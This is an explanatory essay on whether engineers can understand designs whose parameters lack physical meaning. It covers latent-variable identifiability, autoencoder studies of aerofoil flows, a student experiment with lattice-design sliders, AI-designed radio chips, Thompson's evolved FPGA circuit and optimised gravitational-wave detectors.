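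Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They generated five latent variables in 40 groups of 1,000 samples each and mixed them with a neural network. The variables their autoencoder recovered had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. In the published paper, they also claimed a proof for discrete observations, which would include layouts whose elements are either filled or empty, but they later found an error in it and withdrew the claim.

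A label does not have to name a physical quantity. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) uses labels that show which recorded motions came from the same physical system. An engineer who simulates each blade at several wind speeds already has this kind of information, because the results can be grouped by blade.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the guarantees of Khemakhem and colleagues, and a closely related set of results, hold only in the limit of infinite data and give no guidance on how many examples are enough. If an engineer sorted the nearly 1,600 outlines in the Illinois database into five equal groups, each would have about 320, and the engineer couldn't tell from the theorem whether that would be enough.

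Another approach is to restrict the decoder. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists proposals that require it to be nearly linear, to preserve angles, or to preserve distances between neighbouring points. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) claims identifiability without labels if the function that generates the data satisfies an orthogonality condition, the factors are independent, and at most one of them is normally distributed. This is better described as an example of the inductive biases that Locatello and colleagues called for, although the paper presents it as a direct challenge to their impossibility result, which concerns functions without any such restriction. The guarantee would not cover the rotation example, in which both factors are normally distributed. An engineer relying on it also has to assume that real aerofoils satisfy the orthogonality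 condition, without having the true factors to check this against.

Identifying a factor doesn't give it a physical meaning either, since the factor may be no more than a drawing office's style.

### Repeated trainings on aerodynamic data

If the axes are arbitrary, training the same autoencoder repeatedly from different random starts should produce different axes, though something else may stay the same across runs. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Renato Tognaccini, Ettore Saetta and Gianluca Iaccarino examined this with databases of airflow whose physics they already knew. For the first three sets of results, they trained ordinary autoencoders only to reproduce their input, with a mild penalty on large weights in the encoder.

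Tognaccini and colleagues compared each latent space with a map whose axes were known physical quantities, such as angle and camber. A regression score, R², measures how well a weighted sum of the latent variables predicts one physical quantity in cases not used to find the weights. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The study set an R² of 0.85 as the threshold for a sufficient match. Two alignment errors measure how far the whole latent space differs from the physical map, one after the best rotation or reflection and the other after a transformation that may also stretch and skew it. An error of 0 means that the space and the map coincide.

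| Database | Cases | Latent variables | R² for each quantity | Error after rotation or reflection | Error after stretching and skewing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely thin aerofoils, no friction | 55 | 2 | angle and camber: 0.9999–1.0000 | 0.16–0.35 | 0.0001–0.0032 |
| One Joukowski section, no friction | 91 | 2 | angle: 0.997–0.999; lift: 0.9987–0.9995 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Four thin sections, with friction | 124 | 2 | angle: 0.88–0.94; drag: 0.86–0.90; lift: 0.77–0.84; thickness: 0.13–0.29 | angle and lift: 0.68–0.74; angle and drag: 0.41–0.46 | angle and lift: 0.35–0.44; angle and drag: 0.30–0.37 |
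| Four thicker sections, with and without friction | 272 | 3 | angle: 0.94; drag: 0.93; lift: 0.90; thickness: 0.83 | not reported | not reported |

The ranges cover four trainings, and the last row describes a single one.

The thin-aerofoil database combines five midlines with eleven angles to the wind, from 0° to 10°. Each case consists of the pressure load at 257 points along the chord. In all four training runs, the 55 cases formed a regular slanted grid in the latent space, with camber changing along one set of lines and angle along the other. The grid's direction and skew differed between runs, so the first latent variable of one run did not correspond to the first of another. Yet in every run, one weighted sum of the two variables gave the angle almost perfectly, and another gave the camber.

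Only angle and camber varied, so an autoencoder with two latent variables had to record both in some form to reproduce the loads accurately. It is more informative that simple weighted sums of the latent variables recover them, because the networks could have encoded them nonlinearly without losing accuracy. However, this was the easiest possible case, since the load is a linear function of angle and camber in the theory that generated the data. Principal component analysis, a linear method, found the same grid of angle and camber values.

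The frictionless flow around a Joukowski section can be calculated exactly. Tognaccini and colleagues computed the pressure around one symmetrical section at every whole degree of angle of attack from 0° to 90°. They included large angles, where such flows are unrealistic, to make the mathematical problem harder. When they trained an autoencoder with a single latent variable, that variable followed the lowest pressure in the flow, although it could have recorded the angle directly. This happened in four trainings and in the median of 100 autoencoders with varied architectures. The first principal component also followed the lowest pressure. Pressure varies most at the suction peak near the nose, so methods that capture the largest variation will capture the peak, which here is also physically important.

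The scores in the table's second row come from a repeat with two latent variables and the air's velocity added to the data. Only the angle varies in this database, and the 91 cases lie along one gently bending curve. Stretching and skewing can make many such curves coincide, so the high scores are weaker evidence of a match with angle and lift than they seem.

The third database, which produced the low thickness scores mentioned earlier, is more realistic. Its flows have friction, and its angles run from 0° to 30°, far enough for the wing to stall. The four latent spaces were again rotated and distorted versions of one another, and each had recognisable regions for before, during and after the stall. The scores for angle and drag passed the threshold of 0.85 in every run, while lift just missed it and thickness was far below. Drag may have scored well partly because it rises with the angle.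 The alignment errors are closely related to the regression scores, although they look worse. For angle and drag, an error of 0.30 after stretching and skewing means that the latent variables linearly reproduce about 91% of the combined variation.

The third latent variable for the last database came close to representing the Reynolds number. The better score for thickness may be partly due to the two-stage training, the third variable or the new set of sections, which were 12% to 18% thick. One training run is not enough to separate these explanations.

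Tognaccini and colleagues rightly do not regard their findings as a refutation of the impossibility theorem, which allows a particular method to give similar results on particular data. They also note that the organisation of the latent space may depend on how they scaled the data, and that they compared the autoencoders with principal component analysis in only some cases. All four databases are small, with one to three quantities varying in regular steps and at most three latent variables. A collection of real aerofoils is much less orderly. The latent variables also describe flows around known sections, and the quantity they capture best, the angle to the wind, is not part of a blade's shape. The study is therefore indirect evidence about the latent variables that an optimiser would change to design a blade.

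### One axis and the whole space

In the rotation example, neither w₁ nor w₂ measures thickness. Each accounts for half of the variation in thickness and half of the variation in camber. Taken together, they determine both exactly:

thickness = 12% + 1.414% × (w₁ + w₂)

camber = 2% + 0.354% × (w₁ − w₂)

The latent space still represents thickness, but along a diagonal direction instead of an axis. The functions in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues can bend such directions into curves. These functions are invertible, so a complete list of latent values still determines the outline and everything an engineer can measure on it.

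Some relations between designs stay the same under these changes of axes. Suppose the distance between two blades is defined as the amount the decoded outline changes along the shortest route from one to the other. Every equivalent model then gives the same distance, because all of them contain the same outlines. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves that meaningful distances, angles and volumes are identifiable under very mild conditions and without labels, even though the individual latent variables are not. An engineer can therefore have good grounds for saying that two designs are similar without being able to say what a given latent variable means.

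So the first step of the pessimistic argument, that the parameters have no physical meaning, is often true of each latent variable separately but false of the latent space as a whole. It can also be true of the whole space if the encoder has discarded a quantity. The low scores for thickness in the third database do not prove that the networks discarded it, because they might have recorded it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. For an autoencoder trained on outlines, an engineer could test this by passing blades of various thicknesses through the encoder and decoder and measuring the thickness of the outlines that come back. If the thicknesses match the originals, the latent values must contain thickness in some form.

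## Whether designers can learn what abstract parameters do

People often learn by trial and error what a control does without knowing what it measures, and a designer might learn what a latent variable does in the same way. This possibility casts doubt on the second step of the pessimistic argument, which is that designers cannot understand a design if its parameters have no physical meaning.

A designer understands a parameter if they can predict how changing it will affect the design and its performance. *Supporting Designer Learning and Performance in Design Space Exploration* (Chaudhari, Suresh Kumar and Selva, 2021) similarly describes what designers learn as knowledge of how possible designs map to their scores. A designer may be able to make only one of these predictions. For example, they might see that a slider thickens the rear of an aerofoil but not know how this affects the noise,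 or know that raising the slider reduces the noise without having noticed how it changes the outline.

By this definition, people can understand a parameter that has no physical meaning. The rotated slider w₁ always adds thickness and camber in the same proportion, so a designer could learn what it does in a few minutes, even though it measures neither. A nonlinear decoder is harder to learn because the effect of one slider may depend on where the others are set. With five sliders of ten settings each, the other four can be set in 10,000 ways.

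Designers can feel that they understand a parameter when they don't. A designer who has wrongly labelled a slider "thickness" may feel confident, and a questionnaire would not reveal the mistake. *LatentVerse* (2026), which presents a web tool for analysing latent representations, includes a survey asking people whether the tool helped them interpret their own data. The answers are useful to the tool's developers, but to find out whether people understand a parameter, a researcher has to ask them to predict its effects and check whether the predictions are right.

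### An experiment with lattice materials

In *Evaluating Designer Learning and Performance in Interactive Deep Generative Design*, Chaudhari and Selva (2023) asked for such predictions from 42 engineering students at Texas A&M University, ranging from third-year undergraduates to postgraduates. The students designed a flat lattice material, which repeats one small cell in both directions. Each cell has nine nodes in a three-by-three grid, and the designer chooses which pairs of nodes to join with straight links. There are 36 possible links and therefore 2³⁶ possible cells, but neighbouring cells share their edges, so only 2²⁸ (about 270 million) are distinct. The two objectives were to maximise the lattice's vertical stiffness and to minimise the material used. Links could cross only at nodes, and the lattice had to hold together in one piece.

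The software was a conditional variational autoencoder, which gives the decoder some known facts about each example in addition to the latent variables. Chaudhari and Selva trained it on 21,444 lattices from a genetic algorithm, a search program that improves designs by altering and recombining them. The five known facts, which the paper calls semantic features, were the numbers of horizontal lines, vertical lines, diagonals, triangles and "three-stars" (nodes joined to three others). The encoder added five latent variables, the abstract features, which the students saw only as Feature 1 to Feature 5. The decoder drew a lattice from these ten numbers, and another network predicted the lattice's stiffness and the amount of material.

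Training also included a term that rewarded correlation between Feature 2 and stiffness and between Feature 3 and the amount of material. Chaudhari and Selva added it so that at least two abstract features would have an effect that students could learn. They then measured how strongly each feature influenced the two objectives in the trained model:

| Feature | Strong effect on amount of material | Strong effect on stiffness |
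|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | yes | yes |
| Diagonals | yes | yes |
| Horizontal lines | yes | no |
| Triangles | yes | no |
| Three-stars | yes | no |
| Feature 2 | no | yes |
| Feature 3 | yes | no |
| Features 1, 4 and 5 | no | no |

Every student designed lattices in three ways, for eight minutes each:

- **Link editing.** The student chose the links directly and did not use the features.
- **Sliders.** The student changed one feature at a time. The screen showed the new lattice immediately, and its scores when the student clicked a button.
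- **Semi-automated search.** The student chose a starting lattice and a step size. The program then changed several features at once, over about 50 steps in the direction that it predicted would improve the scores, and displayed the step with the best equally weighted total.

Roughly half the students did the tasks in this order, and the rest did them in reverse. For each student, the software randomly assigned five of the ten features to the sliders and the other five to the search. The paper's comparisons of how well students learned a particular feature in these two tasks are therefore between different students.

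### From answers to ability scores

The students answered 16 test questions before the first task and another 16 after link editing. For each question, they saw two lattices and judged which scored higher on one objective. After using the sliders and after the search, they answered 20 questions about features. For each of these, they saw a lattice and the name of a feature, and judged whether increasing that feature alone would increase an objective, decrease it or hardly change it. They could also answer "not sure", which discouraged guessing.

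The feature questions therefore tested only whether students could predict performance. A student who had worked out exactly how Feature 2 rearranges the links, but not how this affects stiffness, would have scored badly.

The simplest score is the proportion of correct answers, but it treats easy and hard questions alike. It also gives no way to divide the credit when the answer depends on several features, as it does when two lattices differ in both triangles and vertical lines. Chaudhari and Selva therefore also used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. For a question about one feature, their model is

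probability of a correct answer = 1/c + (1 − 1/c) × S(α(θ − β))

where θ is the student's ability on that feature, β is the difficulty of the question, and α measures how sharply the question separates students who know the answer from those who don't. S is the S-shaped curve S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1. The number of answers to guess from, c, is 3, because "not sure" is never correct.

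For a question with α = 1 and β = 0, a student with an ability of 0 has a 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67%, probability of answering correctly. The probability is 92% for an ability of 2 and 41% for an ability of −2, not far above the 33% from guessing. If a question involves several features, the model adds up the student's abilities on all of them.

The method starts by assuming that the unknown values θ, α and β each follow a standard bell curve, then uses the answers to revise these assumptions. For each ability, it produces many random samples that together give a range of plausible values instead of a single number.

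### What the students learned

Cohen's d is the usual measure of the size of such differences. It is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Measure | Better result | Worse result | d | p |
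|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two lattices | test after link editing | test before all tasks | 0.78 | < 0.001 |
| Predicting a feature's effect | horizontal lines, vertical lines, diagonals | triangles, three-stars | 0.69 | < 0.001 |
| Predicting a feature's effect | horizontal lines, vertical lines, diagonals | Features 2 and 3 | 0.54 | < 0.001 |
| Predicting the effect of vertical lines | sliders | semi-automated search | 0.40 | 0.03 |
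| Predicting the effect of horizontal lines | sliders | semi-automated search | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The students clearly learned something about lattices. They improved by a similar amount in both task orders, although those who did the tasks in reverse order had used the sliders and the search before the second comparison test.

The comparison with Features 2 and 3 matters most for the pessimistic argument. Both strongly affected one objective, and the students still predicted this effect less well than the effects of lines and diagonals. The much larger gap in the ability scores, a d of 2.23, is doubtful. For paired comparisons, the test statistic is d multiplied by the square root of the number of people, which gives about 14 for 42 students. The paper reports 71.6, which would require about a thousand people. The calculation probably counted each random sample from the model as a separate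 student, so the d of 0.54 from the raw answers is a safer estimate.

Chaudhari and Selva conclude that students learn semantic features better than abstract ones only when performance is sensitive to them. Sensitivity cannot fully explain how well students learned a feature, because the table of features shows that triangles and three-stars affect material strongly and stiffness weakly, as horizontal lines do, yet students learned them less well. Chaudhari and Selva suggest that simplicity also matters, since a triangle takes three links and a horizontal line only one.

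The triangle questions may also have confused students. They asked what happens if the number of triangles changes and everything else stays the same. But a triangle consists of links that the other features already count, so adding one without changing those counts requires moving existing links, which does not necessarily change the amount of material much. A student who reasoned this way would answer "minimal change", but the trained model assigned triangles a strong effect. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a conflict between geometry and the model rather than a failure to learn.

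The evidence that semi-automated search reduces learning is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It concerns two of the ten features, and only the difference for vertical lines reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would reach that threshold. The finding is still plausible, because the search changed five features at once and gave students little opportunity to see what each one did. The comparison covers only the search and the sliders, because students did not take a feature test after link editing.

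### How well the students designed

Chaudhari and Selva converted each objective to a scale from 0 to 1 to compare the designs. One lattice dominates another if it is better on both objectives. The lattices that no other lattice dominates form the Pareto front, the best available compromises between stiffness and weight. The hypervolume is the area that the front dominates on a chart of the two scores, so it increases when a student finds a better compromise or a new kind of compromise.

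| Measure | Better result | Worse result | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new lattices that dominate their starting lattice | semi-automated search (about 20%) | link editing (about 10%) | not reported | not reported |
| Size of the improvement in those lattices | link editing (about twice as large) | semi-automated search | 0.71 | < 0.001 |
| Increase in hypervolume | link editing | semi-automated search | 0.43 | 0.008 |
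| Smallest distance from a perfect score on both objectives | link editing | semi-automated search | 0.45 | 0.003 |

Semi-automated search therefore improved on the starting lattice about twice as often as link editing, but by smaller amounts, and it extended the front less. For example, suppose that both scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a student starts with a lattice that scores 0.5 on each, which gives a hypervolume of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A lattice that scores 0.52 on both dominates the starting lattice and increases the hypervolume to 0.27. A very different lattice that scores 0.8 on stiffness and 0.2 on weight does not dominate the starting lattice, but adding it increases the hypervolume to 0.31.

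The difference between 20% and 10% is less certain than the other results, because the paper gives no effect size or p-value for it. The closest test it reports (d = 0.74, p = 0.004) covers only the search, and compares how many new lattices dominated their starting lattice with how many were dominated by it.

Chaudhari and Selva suggest that the students produced worse designs with the search partly because they had learned less. However, link editing, the task with the best overall results, did not involve the features. The most direct evidence would be whether students who scored higher on the tests produced better lattices, but the paper doesn't report this. Instead, it correlates changes in each feature with changes in hypervolume. Vertical lines have by far the strongest correlation, at 0.63, while the correlations for Features 2 and 3 are 0.06 and 0.12, too small to distinguish from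 zero. This may be because students could use vertical lines effectively but not the abstract features. It could also reflect how the features affect a lattice, regardless of what the students knew.

The search also had limitations unrelated to learning. Chaudhari and Selva acknowledge that it favoured lattices in the middle of the front because it weighted the two objectives equally. They also mention that students may have chosen starting lattices that were too similar, or steps that were too small. A search that aimed for different parts of the front might have done better with the same students.

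### Names, simplicity and practice

The experiment's statistical tests compare features with one another. None checks whether the students' answers about Features 2 and 3 were better than guesses, so the students may have learned a little about these features or nothing. The experiment therefore does not show that people cannot understand abstract parameters.

The students also had very little practice, with only eight minutes for five sliders, or about a minute and a half per slider. According to the paper, the whole group made between 150 and 229 changes to each feature, or roughly four or five per student. That may be enough to confirm what an engineering student already suspects, that vertical lines help to carry a vertical load, but it is hardly enough to discover an unfamiliar pattern whose effect may depend on the other nine features. None of the students had detailed knowledge of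 lattice materials, and an engineer who used the same model every day for a month might do much better.

If the company retrained the model, however, Feature 2 might change the lattice differently, and the engineer would have to relearn what it does. Ordinary engineering knowledge, such as knowledge about vertical links, would still apply to the new model, to a competitor's software and to a lattice drawn by hand.

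The experiment also made the abstract features easier to learn than usual, because the added training term tied each of two features to a single objective. The other three had almost no effect on performance, so there was little else to learn about them. The results for Features 2 and 3 may therefore overstate how well designers can learn latent variables in general.

The semantic features had other advantages over the abstract ones besides their names. Lines and diagonals were simple, the students could count them on the screen, and their effects followed from mechanics the students had probably studied. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these advantages. A cleaner test would give all the students the same slider, but tell half of them that it controls vertical lines and show the other half only the label "Feature 6". Any difference in their predictions would then come from the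 name. Comparing horizontal lines with Feature 3 alone would also help, because both mainly affect the amount of material, but the paper's statistical tests combine each of them with other features.

The results support only the conclusion that novices with a few minutes of practice predict the effects of simple, familiar features better than those of abstract features, even when the abstract features matter. This is a good reason to give designers familiar controls where possible, but it does not establish that parameters without physical meaning are impossible to learn.

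### Later studies and practising engineers

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested whether practising engineers can predict what a latent variable does to a design or its performance. Recent experiments with generative tools mostly measure how good the results are or what people think of the tools.

Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, measured how closely 40 people with an average age of 22 could match a target car wheel. They warn that users may not know what each slider does unless training has tied the latent variables to engineering quantities. *LatentGandr* (2026) compares two interfaces by how well people reconstruct a target image and by their opinions. People can succeed at these matching tasks by recognising a good result, without being able to predict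 it. Chiotti (2025), in *Guiding the Latent Space of Generative Models based on Subjective Human Factors*, used people's ratings of bicycles to guide changes in a latent space, but relied on a classifier to check whether the altered bicycles were more usable.

Other work tests how well people judge finished designs. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) asked 156 students, including 29 drone pilots and hobbyists, to pick the best of two, eight or sixteen AI-generated drones. The students chose best when they saw only performance figures, and adding a picture made their choices worse. They did not have to predict what changing a parameter would do.

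Some studies have involved trained engineers, but with different kinds of tools. *Daphne* (Viros i Martin and Selva, 2020) studied nine people at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who planned satellite missions with an assistant that answers questions. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) observed 20 trained mechanical designers who were new to generative AI. The designers used commercial Autodesk software to create an engine bracket, and some had a voice assistant that a hidden person operated. The researchers compared the quality of the brackets and how the designers worked, then interviewed them.

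The designers' inputs were loads, materials and regions to keep clear, which all have an obvious physical meaning. But an earlier study by the same group found that designers new to the software often failed to produce a feasible part, although they knew the task and ordinary design software well. In the 2025 study, designers with an assistant produced more feasible designs. Questions that led them to imagine or sketch the forces helped, but questions alone had less effect on designers who had already made a wrong assumption. Designers misunderstood the problem even though the inputs had physical meaning, and they did not necessarily notice.

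Prompting people to think about their work doesn't always improve the result. In *Effect of Reflection and Incubation on Artificial-Intelligence-Assisted Design Space Exploration*, Song, Viros-i-Martin and Selva interrupted people who were designing with an AI assistant. Taking a break from the task improved their designs significantly more than answering questions about how they were working.

Designers may also find their own ways to learn. *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (2023) describes a designer who worked with SimuLearn, a tool for shape-changing materials. When the first sketches proved infeasible, the designer tried a series of extreme grid shapes and kept screenshots of what the tool did with each. The designer said in an interview that the screenshots had really helped, but this is a personal account, not a test of predictions.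 An engineer could explore a latent variable similarly, by pushing it to its limits from several different starting designs.

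## Whether a finished design can be understood without its parameters

A designer who never learns what Feature 2 does can still examine the lattice that comes out of the software and work out why it is stiff. The second step of the pessimistic argument overlooks this. It implies that people can understand a design only if its parameters have physical meaning. It is just as tempting to assume the converse, that a design is easy to understand if its parameters do have physical meaning. Both claims are false, although how badly they fail depends on what a person has to know about a design in order to understand it. There are three possibilities:

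- **That it works.** Someone has measured or simulated the design's performance under stated conditions.
- **Which parts matter.** Someone knows how much the performance would suffer if they removed or disabled each part.
- **Why it works.** Someone can derive the performance from the parts and known physics, well enough to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried.

A mechanic who pulls a car's fuses one at a time will find which fuse the headlights depend on without learning any electrical theory.

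### An aerofoil from meaningless numbers

Suppose that an optimiser has settled on four latent values and the decoder has turned them into an outline. From then on, an engineer can ignore the four values. If the upper surface at mid-chord is 9% of the chord above the chord line and the lower surface is 3% below it, the section is 12% thick there, and its midline is (9 − 3)/2 = 3% above the chord. Repeating this along the chord gives the height z of the midline at every position x. With x running from 0 to 1 and written as (1 − cos θ)/2, the theory of thin aerofoils gives the angle of zero lift as

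α₀ = (1/π) ∫ (dz/dx)(1 − cos θ) dθ, with θ running from 0 to π.

If the midline is a parabola that peaks at 3%, its slope dz/dx is 0.12 cos θ and the integral is −0.06 radians, or −3.4°. The formula C = 2π(α − α₀) then gives a predicted lift coefficient of about 0.82 when the section meets the air at 4°. The calculation would be the same if a draughtsman had drawn the outline by hand.

The engineer can find out which parts of the outline matter by changing them, for example by flattening a bulge near the nose, and running the simulator again. The noise is harder to explain because it depends on the turbulent layer of air near the rear edge, but the pressure along the surface, which Kou and colleagues plotted for their quiet sections, shows how that layer is likely to grow. The small margin between their best latent design and the CST design may not be real, and nobody could explain it confidently,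 but the latent variables don't cause that problem.

Aerofoils are a favourable case because engineers have studied them for a century. A latent space might generate objects for which no comparable theory exists. Even so, one design that engineers can explain is enough to show that people can understand a design without meaningful parameters.

### The Princeton radio chips

Radio chips contain passive structures, which are shaped pieces of metal that guide, split or filter a signal without adding power to it. Designers usually choose a textbook template and adjust its dimensions. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (*Nature Communications*, December 2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues instead started from the desired behaviour and used software to find the shape.

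*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) describes the encoding used in this line of work. The engineer divides a small area of the chip into square tiles, each either metal or empty, and an optimiser changes tiles until the structure meets its specification. The result looks like a QR code. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ patterns, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷.

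This encoding has no latent variables, and its tiles have a good deal of physical meaning. An engineer can see each tile under a microscope, and changing its variable adds or removes metal only there. But a single tile rarely explains much about the whole structure. In related work on antennas, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta used deep learning to model how candidate shapes behave, which speeds up the search (*Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*).

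The method has produced working hardware, including power amplifiers that the group designed together with the passive structures. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on a related design method, lists one of the group's amplifiers, whose maximum output power stayed above half its peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz, and later ones for frequencies between 30 and 120 gigahertz.

The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* gives more of his reasoning, which mainly concerns the number of possible layouts rather than failed attempts to explain the chips. He argues that no person can comprehend so many layouts, so human designers build a chip component by component, whereas the software treats it as a single object.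 But a person who cannot survey 10⁹⁷ layouts may still be able to analyse one of them, just as a chess player can explain one game without knowing all possible games.

Sengupta also called the structures complex and random-looking, and designers can't understand them at a glance. Whether they could explain one after careful study was largely untested. Two years later, Zhou and Sengupta wrote that how such structures work "has received little study". The evidence they mention points to familiar components. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) reports measurements of the field near a filter made of tiles. The currents resembled those in two standard radio-engineering parts, coupled lines (parallel strips that exchange energy) and stubs (dead-end branches).

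Zhou and Sengupta then tested whether a language model could explain such structures. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, 22 new layouts as grids of text characters: eight produced by a genetic algorithm, five random, eight hand-drawn loops and one straight line. The model had no calculator or simulator, but the prompt included reference values for simple shapes. For each layout, it had to propose an equivalent circuit, a small network of standard components that behaves like the metal pattern, and predict the structure's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. Impedance is a complex number, measured in ohms, whose imaginary part reflects the energy the structure stores and returns.

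For one optimised layout, the model proposed a ladder of inductors and capacitors that lowers the impedance, followed by an inductor to ground. It predicted an impedance of 6.3 + 9.3j ohms at 40 gigahertz, and a full simulation gave 2.2 + 6.2j. To score such predictions, Zhou and Sengupta used the reflection coefficient, which for a standard 50-ohm line is

Γ = (Z − 50)/(Z + 50)

where Z is the impedance. The size of Γ is the fraction of an incoming wave's height that the structure reflects. The error is the distance between the predicted and simulated values of Γ, which can be at most 2. In this example it is about 0.17. The average for the eight optimised layouts was 0.30 between 20 and 100 gigahertz, against 0.76 for someone who always guessed 50 ohms.

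Much of the error was systematic, because the model predicted features of the response at frequencies about 16% too low. Multiplying its frequencies by 1.19 cut the average error from 0.28 to 0.08 over a slightly narrower range. This improvement suggests that the proposed circuits had roughly the right structure but somewhat inaccurate component values. Zhou and Sengupta fitted the factor to the same eight layouts, however, so it may not work for others.

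The model did even better on the random layouts, with an average error of 0.15. Nobody had designed these patterns to do anything, so an engineer can evidently analyse how a structure behaves without knowing its purpose or how it came about. The model was much worse at inferring a layout's purpose. It identified the optimiser's target frequency to within 15% for only three of the eight optimised layouts.

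A good explanation should also predict the effect of changes. Zhou and Sengupta gave the model seven designs that had failed their specifications and let it change up to twelve tiles in each, with five simulations to check its attempts. In one design, it identified a large piece of metal that was connected only to ground. Changing two tiles cut the piece off from ground and joined it to the signal path, where it would act as a capacitor. The model predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46. All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications.

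Zhou and Sengupta did not compare these repairs with random edits under the same limits, so the five simulations may account for part of the success. The first edits are better evidence for the explanations, because the model made them before receiving any feedback on its own changes. All seven first edits improved the design, and two met the specification. Across all scored edits, the model correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall in 21 of 26 cases.

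These results show that "cannot" is too strong for the structures in the study. Nobody tested whether human designers would find the proposed circuits enlightening, however, and the layouts had only one layer of metal. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), which promotes a rival method, notes that the earlier Princeton work had the same limit and that a modern chip can have up to two dozen layers. Engineers may also be able to avoid some of the strangeness of these designs. *K-TRAIL* lists a 2026 conference paper from Sengupta's group on amplifiers with "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive".

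### A circuit that depended on unconnected cells

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of identical cells whose functions and connections the user sets by loading bits into the chip's memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells with 18 bits each, so every candidate design was a list of 1,800 bits. Each bit controls a known switch on the chip.

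The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. The cells respond in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds, so the circuit had to time intervals at least 20,000 times longer than the delay of a single cell.

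A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip, applied ten half-second tones at two frequencies, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average outputs for the two. At five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations of 50 candidates took about two weeks. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. He traced the connections and found that about half the cells had no path to the output. He also wrote a program that picked cells at random, whether or not they had such a path, froze each one at a constant 0 or 1, and left it frozen if the score didn't fall. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect individually, but freezing them all together caused a noticeable loss. Thompson checked these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

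Thompson was left with 32 cells that the circuit needed, including some with no path to the output. Freezing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. He knew that the circuit worked and which parts mattered, but he couldn't explain how it told the tones apart.

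Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit in much more detail and found that it has three sections. When the input voltage rises, the first two stop all activity within 20 nanoseconds, and the third keeps the output steady. When the input falls, the first section begins to oscillate. Its initial oscillation depends on how long the input was high, which is 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. The other two sections turn this difference into a steady output within 200 nanoseconds.

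This also explained the unconnected cells. They lie on or next to the paths of signals from the first section to the other two, and the circuit works only if those signals arrive at the right times. In simulations, changing the delays had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of the pulse affects the first section, because the circuit is inactive throughout the pulse. Its power consumption drops to the resting level, and a detector they built to catch very brief signals found none. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. They guessed that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip.

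Although incomplete, the explanation helped Thompson and Layzell judge whether the circuit might work for weeks and then suddenly behave differently, which a short test would not reveal. They considered such a change highly unlikely because the input resets the circuit to the same logical state in every cycle.

Knowing what all 1,800 bits meant was of limited help because the bits describe the chip as a set of logic gates, and the circuit also relied on physical properties that this description omits, such as exact delays. The circuit worked perfectly only over a range of about 10 °C, and the best design's score fell by about 7% when Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip.

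### Gravitational-wave detectors

The parameters in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) have an even clearer physical meaning. A gravitational wave stretches space very slightly in one direction and squeezes it in another. The American LIGO detectors measure this by splitting a laser beam between two arms, each four kilometres long, and comparing the light that returns. The search's parameters were laser power, the share of light that each mirror lets through, the masses of the mirrors, the distances between them and similar quantities. All of them can be used in a physical explanation of the detector's sensitivity.

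The search began from a template, a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. Letting a mirror transmit almost all the light effectively removes it, so the parameters also determine the layout. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 parameters, and a five-by-five grid has 463. An optimiser repeatedly adjusted designs from a large pool to make them more sensitive without overloading the mirrors or light sensors. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor.

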